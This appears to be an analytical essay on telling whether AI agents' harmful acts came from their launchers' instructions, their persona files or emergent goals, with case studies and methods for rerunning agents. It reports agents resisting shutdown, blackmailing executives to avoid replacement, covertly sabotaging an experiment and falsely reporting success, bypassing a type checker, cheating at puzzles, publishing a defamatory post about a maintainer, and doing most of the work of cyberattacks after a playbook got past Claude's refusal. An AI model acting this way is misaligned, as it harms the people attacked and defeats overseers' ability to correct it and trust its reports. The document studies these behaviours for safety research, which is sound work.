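The humans chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They approved the step from scouting a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials to move deeper, and had the final say on which data to take. Between these approvals, Claude mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, tried the stolen passwords on one system after another, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one database theft, Claude did two to six hours of this work, including creating a hidden account for later access, and humans spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing it.

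In the GTG-1002 case, the agent was highly autonomous, but it caused harm by faithfully carrying out a malicious request. An agent can therefore do nearly all the work of an attack, and choose most of the steps, with no aim beyond the one its launcher gave it. People who argue about incidents often mistakenly infer from an agent's autonomy that it wanted to do what it did.

The case also shows that an investigator can miss a lot by reading only part of the records. The group's software split each attack into small jobs and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents, and each job looked legitimate on its own. A single sub-agent's log would have shown a routine technical request and a model complying with it. The group's malicious intent lay in the software that assigned the jobs and in the false story about defensive testing. The agents' own reports were also unreliable, since Claude sometimes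 claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

Anthropic can describe the division of labour in detail because it had the provider's logs. It acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude, so its estimate leaves out whatever the humans did with other tools or among themselves. The report reproduces none of the prompts, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of them.

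Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and an OpenAI model against nine Mexican government agencies, according to the security company Gambit Security. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* says that researchers discovered what had happened only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, an unofficial wiki page that summarises Gambit's technical report, says the recovered material included 1,088 logged prompts and 5,317 commands that the AI executed, about five per prompt.

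One exchange in that record is better evidence of the launcher's intent than the totals are. The attacker presented the work as a bug bounty, a scheme in which organisations pay outsiders to find security flaws, and then asked Claude to delete logs and command history. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) quotes Claude's objection, from a transcript that Gambit supplied, that in a legitimate bug bounty "you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past its safeguards. A careless launcher might ask for something harmful once, but a launcher who hears why the request looks criminal and then finds another way to make it is hard to call careless. This evidence depends on the order of the messages, which a summary of what the launcher "asked for" would lose.

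In this human-directed attack, the agent also made a choice that might be called its own. The wiki page quotes Dragos, an industrial security company, as saying that Claude "independently identified" the importance of the control systems at one target, a water utility, and looked for ways into them. Whether this was overreach depends on what the attacker had typed just before, which investigators can look for in the logged prompts. An order to find the most valuable systems on the network would cover what Claude did, but an order to copy the customer database would not.

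The account has weak points. Check Point describes a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that Gambit attributed the attack to a small group. SC Media notes that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) records the denials but classifies the event as an incident where harm occurred. The denials concern whether data was stolen, not what the prompts asked for.

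### The matplotlib agent

Nobody doubts what those launchers were after. In the matplotlib case, people disagree about exactly that.

In February 2026 the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, which belonged to an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. He explains in a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to be involved in new code, and that he had set this task aside to give beginners practice. He had spent longer writing up the task than he would have spent doing it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

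The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh by name of gatekeeping and prejudice. Shambaugh says the post included invented facts. The agent then linked to it in the public discussion of its code. An apology post followed, but the original post stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh made a partial reconstruction from GitHub's public record. He plotted the account's activity using a method sent to him by a reader, Robert Lehmann, and found that the account ran without a break for about 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, acting at regular intervals day and night. The attack appeared about 8 hours in. He also tried to draw inferences from the time of day, but gave up because much of the activity was a response to other people and probably reflected when American users were awake.

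No human works for 59 hours without sleep, so the record is strong evidence that software was running the account, but much weaker evidence about who wanted the attack. The agent submitted its code, had it rejected and published the post, all within the first eight hours of the run. A single message from the launcher during those hours, or a standing order to hit back at critics, would have left the same public trace. In a link post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do alone, but that it is trivial to prompt one to do it while staying in full control.

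### The operator's account

The person behind the agent came forward anonymously after it had run for six more days. Shambaugh reproduces much of the statement in a later part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, set its own schedule for checking GitHub, and blog often about its work and interactions there. Their messages were short, and when the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication, and that when the agent reported the bad reception, they told it only to act more professionally.

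If this is true, the instructions nearly called for the post, though nobody intended that. An agent told to blog about its GitHub dealings and to answer people without checking first would be expected to write publicly about a rejection. The personal attack still needs explaining.

In the denial, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" between a sentence denying that they ordered the attack and one denying that they reviewed the post. The context suggests that the operator left out a "not", but read literally, the sentence is a confession. Because the operator is anonymous, nobody can easily question them about it.

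The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md. It opens with the claim that the agent is "a scientific programming God!" and, below the line about not standing down, includes the instruction "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". A short section headed "The Only Real Rule" counters these lines. It begins "Don't be an asshole" and ends "Everything else is fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file is. It contains no mention of retaliation and none of the elaborate tricks people use to break a model's safety training.

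The operator said they switched between several models from different providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. Nobody has established which model wrote the attack.

The operator's word is the only evidence for the initial instructions, the brevity of the messages, the absence of an order to attack, the failure to read the post, and the rotation between models. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* presents the central denials as claims. The persona file has a little more support, because the agent published a matching text in a farewell post, though without the last several lines. But the operator showed they could upload to the agent's blog, so the two copies are not independent. Neither copy proves which version of the file the agent was using on the night of the attack.

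### Testing the explanations

Shambaugh publicly estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human posed as an agent. For the 5 per cent, he cited the novelty of the attack and the Moltbook study, which he took to show that humans masquerading as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity there. Li's figure counts accounts with irregular timing, so it doesn't support that reading, and the 59-hour run makes a lone human typist very unlikely anyway.

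Commentators have mostly argued over whether the agent followed its persona, was misaligned, or acted under secret direction. The first two can both be true if "misaligned" means only that the post went against the operator's intentions or the maintainer's interests. In the table, "misaligned" means that a trained tendency or an emergent goal, such as getting the agent's code accepted by any means, would have produced the attack even with a mild persona file. Misalignment has to be defined this strongly to be an alternative to the persona explanation.

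| Evidence | Followed its persona | Misaligned | Secretly directed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59-hour run, attack 8 hours in | Expected | Expected | Possible with one message | GitHub's record |
| Long posts, written fast, with invented facts | Expected | Expected | Expected, since the agent would do the writing | The blog |
| Orders to blog and to reply without asking | Explain why it published | Explain the means, not the motive | Make a special order less necessary | Operator, though the blog already existed |
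| Combative lines in SOUL.md | Predict a fight | Make a separate goal less necessary | Could be a cover story | Operator and the agent's blog |
| "Don't be an asshole" | Counts against | Fits | Fits | Operator and the agent's blog |
| Apology, no further attacks | Fits poorly with not standing down | Counts against a lasting goal | Counts against trolling | The blog and GitHub |
| Six more days of running | Little bearing | Little bearing | Slightly favours | GitHub's record |
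| Rotation between models | Little bearing | Untestable without knowing the model | Would help to hide an order | Operator |

The persona explains more of the agent's behavior than the alternatives do, and with fewer assumptions. The explanation is incomplete, because the post broke one of the persona file's own rules, "Don't be an asshole". The file also included "Don't stand down" and didn't specify which rule took priority, so the model had to weigh them. Training presumably influenced how it did so, and a different model with the same file might have written a grumpy but harmless post. Some of what people call misalignment could therefore have contributed even if the persona explanation is right. There is no good evidence that the agent had a goal that would have persisted if the file had been changed. The apology is some evidence that it didn't, although the operator's remark about acting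 more professionally may have prompted the apology.

Secret direction by the operator is harder to dismiss than Shambaugh's odds suggest. Many of his 14 or so arguments for autonomy show only that a model wrote and uploaded the text. For example, the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have the polish of machine prose and straight apostrophes. This makes it unlikely that the operator typed the attack, but they could still have asked for it. Their denial is weak evidence, because an operator who had ordered the attack would have nearly as much reason to deny it as one who had not.

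The remaining evidence for autonomy is mostly about motive. Nobody had much reason to expect that the post would attract attention, the agent attacked no one else, and the operator did eventually come forward. The anonymity, the half-hearted apology and the unexplained six days count against autonomy. The launch of a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading also suggests a possible profit motive, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists unconnected to the operator were probably responsible. Overall, the evidence about motive favours autonomy but doesn't settle the question. Shambaugh's estimate of 75 per cent seems defensible, as long as readers notice that it leaves a one-in-four chance that a human directed or wrote the attack. The AI Incident Database keeps its copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* under an incident title in which the agent "allegedly" published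 the post, and that wording is about right.

The agent's own statements don't help much. The forensic part of Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes a later comment in which the agent wrote that its operator had told it, after the matplotlib incident, to stop wasting effort on arguments. That supports the operator's story. But the same comment seemed to say that the agent had deployed itself and given itself the guidance, and Shambaugh advised against relying on it much. One of his readers also reported that strangers had by then filled the agent's pages with attempted prompt injections, which may have influenced its later statements.

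### Who wrote the persona file?

Shambaugh's 75 per cent estimate covers two possible histories of the SOUL.md file. In one, the operator wrote a combative file and neglected the consequences. In the other, the agent edited the file bit by bit until it became combative, a process Shambaugh calls value drift. He suspects the truth lies between the two.

The agent's instructions could have drifted from what the operator first wrote. OpenClaw's default file tells the agent that it is "becoming someone" and invites it to update the text as it learns who it is. The operator said that they didn't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared or changed. They also said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, where it could have picked up a more belligerent tone. Several lines also read as if a machine had written them.

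Some lines in the file contain mistakes that language models seldom make unless they are copying someone, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and, in the free-speech passage, "1st ammendment". A human therefore probably wrote these lines. This casts some doubt on the operator's claim not to know how the free-speech line got there, though they may have forgotten, or the agent may have copied the phrase from another user. The operator also had an incentive to understate their part. The file told the agent to inform its user of any change, so if the agent had altered the file over time, there should be messages saying so. The operator has published none.

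If the agent itself wrote "Don't stand down", no human supplied that aim, but it still might not count as an emergent goal. The launcher could delete the line, and nobody knows whether the agent would have written it again. The fix would also differ from the fix for a badly written persona. The launcher would need to make the file read-only or review every edit, because starting with a politer file might only delay the problem.

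A version history of SOUL.md could have shown which of these accounts is right, and Shambaugh asked for one before the operator appeared. The operator's messages from the eight hours before the post could have shown whether anyone ordered it. Both would have been on the agent's server, but the operator deleted that server and the agent's virtual machine, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Because the operator rotated among model providers, each may have held part of the same conversation. Any provider that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the relevant night by mid-March.

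## Rerunning the agent with different instructions

A counterfactual rerun puts the same model in the same situation with one element changed, to see whether its behaviour changes. If the matplotlib agent's files had survived and anyone had known which model it was using, an investigator could have removed "Don't stand down" from SOUL.md, rerun the model in the same situation, and counted how often it still attacked the maintainer.

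### How to run one

An investigator first has to recreate the situation the agent was in. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on diagnosing bad behaviour in AI models, says this requires at least the full message history and a snapshot of the file system. For the booking agent, that means the engineer's message, the persona and memory files as they stood on Friday, and the software on the original server. The agent also dealt with outside services that may have changed since. The essay suggests another language model could simulate their replies, but a simulated server company might differ from the real one in an important detail.

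The investigator next runs the restored situation many times without changing anything. One rerun is weak evidence because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different acts. Suppose the agent copies itself in 60 of 100 unchanged reruns. The investigator then changes one element, runs the agent another 100 times, and compares the rates.

| Change | If copying becomes rarer | If copying is as common as before |
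|---|---|---|
| Remove "keep the service running" | The instruction contributed | Something else was enough to cause the copying |
| Clarify it: "never start new servers" | The agent obeys a clear limit, so vagueness contributed | Vagueness is a poor explanation, and overreach, a trained tendency or an emergent goal becomes more likely |
| Reword it without changing its meaning | The model is sensitive to wording, so small drops after other edits mean little | Other edits are easier to interpret |
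| Use a neutral persona file | The persona contributed | The agent didn't need the persona to act this way |
| Use a different model | The first model's training contributed | The instructions may be to blame, or a habit that both models learned in training |

Aditya and Gerson carried out most of these steps on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model had to improve an email asking investors for money. While reading the company's files, it found a legal review showing that the main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product for surveillance of ethnic minorities. In 65 per cent of runs, Kimi added a warning to the email. When they replaced the review with a mundane document, the rate fell to zero, so the surveillance prompted the warnings. Removing only the ethical content cut the rate to 35 per cent, and removing several suspected causes together cut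 it to about 3 per cent. DeepSeek v3.2 never warned the investors, so the files alone don't explain what Kimi did.

They also varied the email's recipient. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88 per cent of runs when writing to the company's board, 29 per cent to a reporter, 23 per cent to a regulator and 11 per cent to landlords. A model whose only goal was to expose wrongdoing would presumably have told the regulator more often. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake in the company mattered, which would have been hard to guess from a single transcript.

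Edits to a prompt can also mislead the investigator. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists three common problems, all of which could arise with the booking agent. First, an edit may be incomplete, since deleting "Don't stand down" from a persona file achieves little if the memory file repeats it. Second, an edit may have side effects. The line "do not copy yourself" might make the model suspect a safety test, and that suspicion could be what changes its behaviour. Third, causes can interact. If the persona file and a web page each give the agent enough encouragement to make copies, removing only one changes nothing, and the investigator wrongly concludes that neither was a cause. Aditya and Gerson saw a version of this when moving the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but lowered the rate once they had removed several stronger causes.

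One way to guard against these mistakes is to use the explanation to predict something new. Anthropic judges explanations this way in its work on CHIVE, an automated system that finds odd behaviour and edits prompts to investigate it. If misleading parameter names caused a model's coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. An investigator who blames the vague instruction for the booking agent's extra servers should be able to predict which other vague instructions will lead to extra servers.

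*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach, estimating how 12 features of a situation, six strategic and six not, affect the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. If an agent misbehaves mostly when the strategic features change, that is some evidence of calculation. Strong effects from the other six would make calculation a less complete explanation. The work responds to two criticisms described in UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* The first is that researchers often find alarming behaviour by searching for it, which leaves its real frequency unclear. The second is that the behaviour often has an innocent explanation.

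### The shutdown dispute

The best-known argument over reruns concerns experiments by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In these experiments, a model has to solve a short series of arithmetic problems at a command line, running a command to fetch each one. After a few problems, the model gets a warning that the next fetch will shut down the machine. It can allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown script, for instance by rewriting it.

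*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete their task. Even when explicitly told not to interfere with the mechanism, some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials (95 per cent confidence interval 96 to 98).

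Palisade reached these results by varying the prompt. In early tests, the prompt didn't mention shutdown in advance, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Palisade then told models to allow the shutdown, added that they should do so even with the task unfinished, and finally gave this order priority over every other instruction. Clearer wording reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it in some OpenAI models.

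Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. This is surprising because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight. Neither confusion about priorities nor a wish to survive obviously predicts this result. One guess is that the models gave too much weight to whatever they read last, since the user's message came later and contained the task.

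Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, thought the models might be confused because the prompt told them to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Summerfield and colleagues' dessert example illustrates this kind of contradiction. The DeepMind researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several conditions.

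| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure overstates the resistance, because DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including looking at the files or trying to submit answers early. Palisade counted only successful interference with the shutdown. The change down the column is more informative than any single figure. When the instructions spelled out the priority, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the case among ten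 alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations.

An independent replication supports part of DeepMind's case. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a one-week project that tested o4-mini using Palisade's code and measure. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs under Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 runs under prompts modelled on DeepMind's. In Palisade's larger sample, the rate was 23.4 per cent. If the new prompts had made no difference, the chance of all 15 cases falling under the old ones would be below 1 in 30,000. However, the replication changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so it can't show which change mattered.

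Palisade replied that clear instructions had not eliminated the behaviour in its own tests, and concluded that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation" (CleanTechnica, 2025). It had also tried harder maths problems, in case models suspected a hidden trick in the easy ones, and found almost no difference. DeepMind tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than the prompts DeepMind had written. DeepMind took this as further evidence that the behaviour depends on wording, since clearer wording shouldn't overcome a strong drive to survive.

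Both sides have a point. DeepMind showed that a suitable instruction stops the behaviour in three models, but that doesn't explain why other models resisted an explicit order in nearly every trial. The blunter the order, the harder it is to call it ambiguous. However, a researcher who tries enough prompts can probably find one that produces a given behaviour and another that removes it, so readers need to know how many prompts each side tried as well as the result of its best one.

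### Protecting the task or protecting itself

Both teams think the models were largely trying to finish the maths, so they disagree less about motive than the headlines suggest. Palisade's title names incomplete tasks as the cause, and Palisade doesn't regard a general drive to survive as the main explanation.

An agent can resist shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from doing its current job. This task-bound self-preservation should disappear once the job is finished or the launcher says that stopping matters more. An agent could also value its own continued existence whatever its job is. This general self-preservation should show up even when the agent has nothing left to do. DeepMind's last condition separates the two well because the maths was already finished, so shutdown no longer threatened the task. All three models complied every time.

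Other results are harder to classify. Palisade found that models resisted far more often after reading that they would "never run again". DeepMind found that the threat of replacement had no effect, but its prompt already gave shutdown the highest priority, whereas Palisade's left more room for doubt. Perhaps the models have a weak preference for staying on, which clear orders override, or perhaps the melodramatic sentence makes them behave like an AI in a film. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right.

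Fortune (2026) describes a study in which models disabled shutdown and copied weights to preserve other models. Although this isn't self-protection, a model may protect a peer because it needs the peer's help with its task. Rerunning the scenario with a peer that plays no part in the task would test this.

People disagree about how reassuring task-bound resistance is. Optimists argue that if the aim comes from the launcher's instruction, the launcher can also limit it, perhaps with one sentence giving obedience priority over the task. An agent with a lasting aim of its own might ignore that sentence. Pessimists reply that, because of instrumental convergence, an agent could decide afresh in each session to keep itself running and acquire resources, so the pattern could persist even if no goal carried over between sessions. The launcher would also have to foresee each harmful shortcut or find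 a general instruction that rules them all out, and nobody has shown that a sentence about shutdown also prevents unauthorised spending, for example.

An agent that resists only to complete its assigned task hasn't developed a goal of its own. If the booking agent copied itself only to serve the engineer's request, it should delete the copies when she cancels that request.

### The blackmail experiments

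Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) varied the task and the threat to the agent separately. It tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. As Fortune notes, models sometimes did harm even when explicitly instructed not to, but Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in real deployments.

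In some versions, the agent's assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. In others, the agent faced replacement with no such conflict. When Anthropic removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement, blackmail almost disappeared. When it removed only the conflict, most models still blackmailed Kyle, even though the company had written in emails that the replacement would have the same goals. In a related scenario, some models leaked documents to a competitor when they faced a goal conflict but no threat of replacement.

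The threat-only result is better evidence of general self-preservation than Palisade's, because the agent had no explicit goal that being replaced would stop it from achieving. Anthropic was cautious about the cause. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, some reasoned that losing them would hurt the company, and some distrusted what Kyle said about the new model.

Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario steered the models. According to the study's supplementary material, the researchers closed off other ways for the agent to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the results show models can produce blackmail, but say the results reveal little about how often this would happen in a less contrived setting. They compare the models to an actor who plays a gangster, whose convincing threats on stage aren't evidence that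 the actor threatens people at home.

A rerun supports the charge that instructions steered the agent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes work by Hopman and colleagues on a one-sentence instruction that told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed in 86 per cent of runs with the instruction and 18 per cent without it. The instruction therefore accounted for most of the blackmail, though the 18 per cent rate without it would still be shocking for an employee.

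Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, reran the blackmail scenario from points inside the models' written reasoning. They collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four open models, removed one sentence at a time, and let the model continue 100 times from that point. If the same idea came back later, they removed it again. Statements about survival were the easiest to eliminate, usually after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival was mostly rationalisation. The test can't rule out a disposition that influences the model without appearing in its reasoning, but it weakens the popular reading that the models chose blackmail in order to survive.

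They also found that adding handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail to the model's reasoning had almost no effect on whether it blackmailed. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail completely. So if an investigator edits an agent's reasoning by hand and its behavior doesn't change, this may show only that the inserted text was unlike what the agent would have written there.

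The comparison between conditions still has some value despite the objection about steering. Anthropic used much the same contrived story with and without the threat, so the contrivance alone doesn't explain the difference in behavior. But a threat of replacement changes the story as well as the agent's incentives, and a model may produce blackmail because it is a natural next scene in a story about an AI that is about to be replaced. A better test would pair the threat with a less dramatic situation in which the agent has an easy and legitimate way to object.

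### Confusion or intent in newer models

Experiments on newer models test whether a model knows it is going against its user's wishes. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, recommends reading the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the environment. In one of its cases, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type checker and one small file to a software library. The checker found many old errors and blocked the change. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the checker when it should have fixed the errors.

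The researchers suspected that Kimi was avoiding effort. If so, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. They also asked Kimi what someone else should do in the same position. It never recommended leaving the errors alone, which makes a misunderstanding unlikely. They then let Kimi choose how closely a reviewer would check its work. A model hiding something might choose a narrow review more often after cheating, but Kimi never showed this pattern. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They stressed that the review test could have missed misalignment, for example if Kimi had recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

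Changing the instructions had different effects in other cases. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated on another task by copying answers from a validation set into the prompt it was writing. It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, which suggests that the cheating came from poor judgement. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and prompts did little to stop it, but most of the cheating disappeared when it played against a human. A trained tendency to win at puzzles, held back when a person would lose out, explains this better than vague instructions do. *Model Incrimination* also found that reward hacking was strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

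*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up to the blackmail study, provides the clearest evidence of a model knowingly overriding an instruction. It put models in a simulated AI laboratory where the agent had already objected to an experiment and the project lead had made a final decision to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. In one run, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success, then admitted when asked directly that it had put its own judgement above its orders. Most other models interfered at least sometimes, but almost always told the team.

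The model in that run clearly knew what the project lead wanted, so confusion about the instructions is a weak explanation. But the scenario gave it reasons to object: its system prompt described it as the team's unofficial technical lead, and its message history contained earlier protests in its name. A rerun without that history would show whether Gemini objects to such experiments in general or was continuing the role it had been given. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. Lynch and colleagues caution that they searched for dramatic failures and adjusted the scenario around particular models, so the rates aren't a fair basis for ranking models. They also say that Anthropic has greatly reduced misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests.

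*Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that the line between "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" is blurred in current models, whose abilities are uneven. As models improve, confusion should become a less convincing explanation, because a model that can manage a complex software project is less likely to have misunderstood "don't delete this file". It may still have learned to treat such orders as obstacles, which is a reason to test its training as well as its comprehension.

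### How many clean reruns are enough?

Suppose an investigator clarifies the prompt and the behaviour doesn't recur in n runs. If its true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To find the highest plausible rate, she sets this probability to 5 per cent. Then pn is ln 20, or about 3, so p is about 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95 per cent of the time.

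After 300 clean reruns, the behaviour could therefore still occur in up to 1 per cent of runs, or about 100 cases if 10,000 agents each enter the same situation once. DeepMind's 1,000 clean runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro lower that bound to 0.3 per cent, or 30 cases, while the 100 clean runs in BlueDot's replication give a bound of 3 per cent. An investigator would need about 30,000 clean reruns to lower the bound to one expected case among 10,000 agents.

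Small tests cannot rule out much higher rates. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times, and ten models never covertly sabotaged the experiment. For any one of those ten, the exact upper bound on its rate of covert sabotage is about 14 per cent. Pooling all 200 runs lowers the bound to 1.5 per cent, but that applies to the average across the ten models, and one of them could have a much higher rate.

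The bound also assumes that the reruns resemble real use. If the model recognises the restored situation as a test, or a simulated website leaves out the page that triggered the behaviour, even many clean runs could give false reassurance. Because the bound is only an upper limit, 300 clean runs don't make a true rate of 1 per cent likely, and the rate might be zero.

Rare behaviour may not recur even when nothing has changed. If the booking agent copies itself once in 1,000 runs, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 unchanged reruns will contain no copying at all. Such a result wouldn't show that a hacker caused the original copying. The engineer also can't learn much about the effect of a new prompt from so few runs. Suppose she gets 3 cases in 300 runs with the old prompt and none in 300 with the new one. Even if the prompts were equally risky, all three cases would fall under the old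 one about one time in eight, which is too often to credit the new wording with the improvement.

She can learn more from the same number of runs by starting them closer to the copying. If the log shows that the agent was comparing server prices on Saturday night, she can restore that moment and run it forward hundreds of times. Copying will probably be more common in these runs, so differences between prompts will be easier to see. The resulting rate applies only to agents that have already begun comparing prices, so she still has to estimate how often an agent gets that far.

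### When a clearer prompt removes the behaviour

If a clearer prompt reliably stops an agent from doing harm, the launcher has a useful fix, but the cause may still lie partly in training. The agent's obedience to a clear prohibition doesn't explain why it acted as it did without one. An agent told only to keep a service running could ask before spending money, try the cheapest repair, or rent three servers. If it regularly rents servers, something made it interpret the vague instruction that way.

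Comparing models helps to identify the cause. In Palisade's experiments, models differed substantially in how often they resisted shutdown. We would expect more similar behavior if ambiguous wording were the whole explanation. Developers often train models on automatically graded tasks that reward finishing but not stopping early. A model trained this way may keep working whenever its instructions leave any doubt about whether it should stop. Palisade has also suggested that the last stages of training might unintentionally encourage models to preserve their own functioning, according to CleanTechnica. No one has tested either account by retraining a model without the suspected reward, which would provide much better evidence than changing the prompt again.

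A tendency like this can fit the definition of a trained tendency even though one sentence suppresses it, because it still appears across the many prompts that don't forbid the act. The engineer can add "never start new servers" to her instructions, but engineers at other firms won't know that they need to add it to theirs.

An investigator can look for the tendency by keeping the new prohibition in place and giving the agent another way to overreach for the same purpose. With new servers forbidden, the booking agent might upgrade the old one to the most expensive plan, or turn off the firm's other websites to free up memory. If it does either, the prohibition has blocked one behavior that came from a broader disposition. If it asks the engineer what to do, the clearer instruction may have taught it something more general about what she wants.

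If the agent behaves the same way after getting clearer instructions, that doesn't prove it has an emergent goal either. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept cheating at puzzles after researchers told it to stop, but training that rewarded winning could explain this even if the model had no aim beyond the puzzle. To make the case for an emergent goal, investigators would have to change the task and find the agent still working towards the same end in situations where neither its instructions nor the habits rewarded in training would lead it there.

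## Acts that the instructions do not account for

Investigators can't rerun an agent if its files are gone or nobody knows which model it used, but they may still have a log of what it did. That log may contain acts that the instructions don't seem to explain. The table lists seven kinds of act that could be evidence of an emergent goal rather than faithful execution of the instructions, with a more ordinary explanation for each.

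| Act | Competing explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated limit | The limit stood in the way of the task, or the agent lost track of it during a long run | Whether a fresh reminder stops the agent |
| Hiding conduct from the launcher | Training rewarded work that looked finished, so the agent covers up its shortcuts | Whether the hidden conduct served the task |
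| Resisting the launcher's correction | The correction conflicts with an earlier order | Whether the agent yields once the launcher says which order comes first |
| Continuing after the task ends | The agent doesn't know that the task has ended, or has no way to stop | Whether it stops once it has a way to |
| Giving up the assigned task for something else | A third party planted an instruction, or the task was impossible and the agent drifted | Whether the new activity matches any text the agent had read |
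| Gathering resources the task cannot use | The agent misjudged what it would need, training rewarded hoarding, or an intruder was using the machine | What the agent does with the resources |
| Pursuing the same aim under unrelated prompts | The runs share a persona or memory file, or training rewarded the behaviour | Whether the aim survives without the shared text |

### Why some acts weigh more than others

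Breaking a stated limit is weak evidence of an emergent goal because the assigned task often gives the agent a reason to break it. Suppose the booking engineer had capped spending at £50 and the agent had spent £200 on servers. An agent that cared only about keeping the site up would have had reason to overspend, because the cap made that harder.

Now suppose she closed the site for good on Sunday, the agent confirmed that the job was over, and on Monday it rented a fourth server. A closed site doesn't need a server, so a goal of keeping the site online can't explain the rental.

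Suppose, for illustration, that agents with a survival goal would break the cap on 30 per cent of such weekends and agents without one on 20 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 10 per cent prior probability of a survival goal to about 14 per cent. If the figures for the Monday purchase are 30 per cent and 1 per cent, the ratio is 30 and the same prior rises to about 77 per cent.

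The assigned task also doesn't explain an agent's acts when the agent abandons it for something else, gathers resources that are no use for the task, or pursues the same aim under unrelated prompts. Such acts are strong evidence against faithful execution and overreach, because in both the agent is serving its task. They are weaker evidence for an emergent goal, because errors, prompt injections and trained tendencies can also produce acts that don't serve the task. In the Monday example, 1 per cent would be much too low if the agent's memory file still contained the line "keep the service running".

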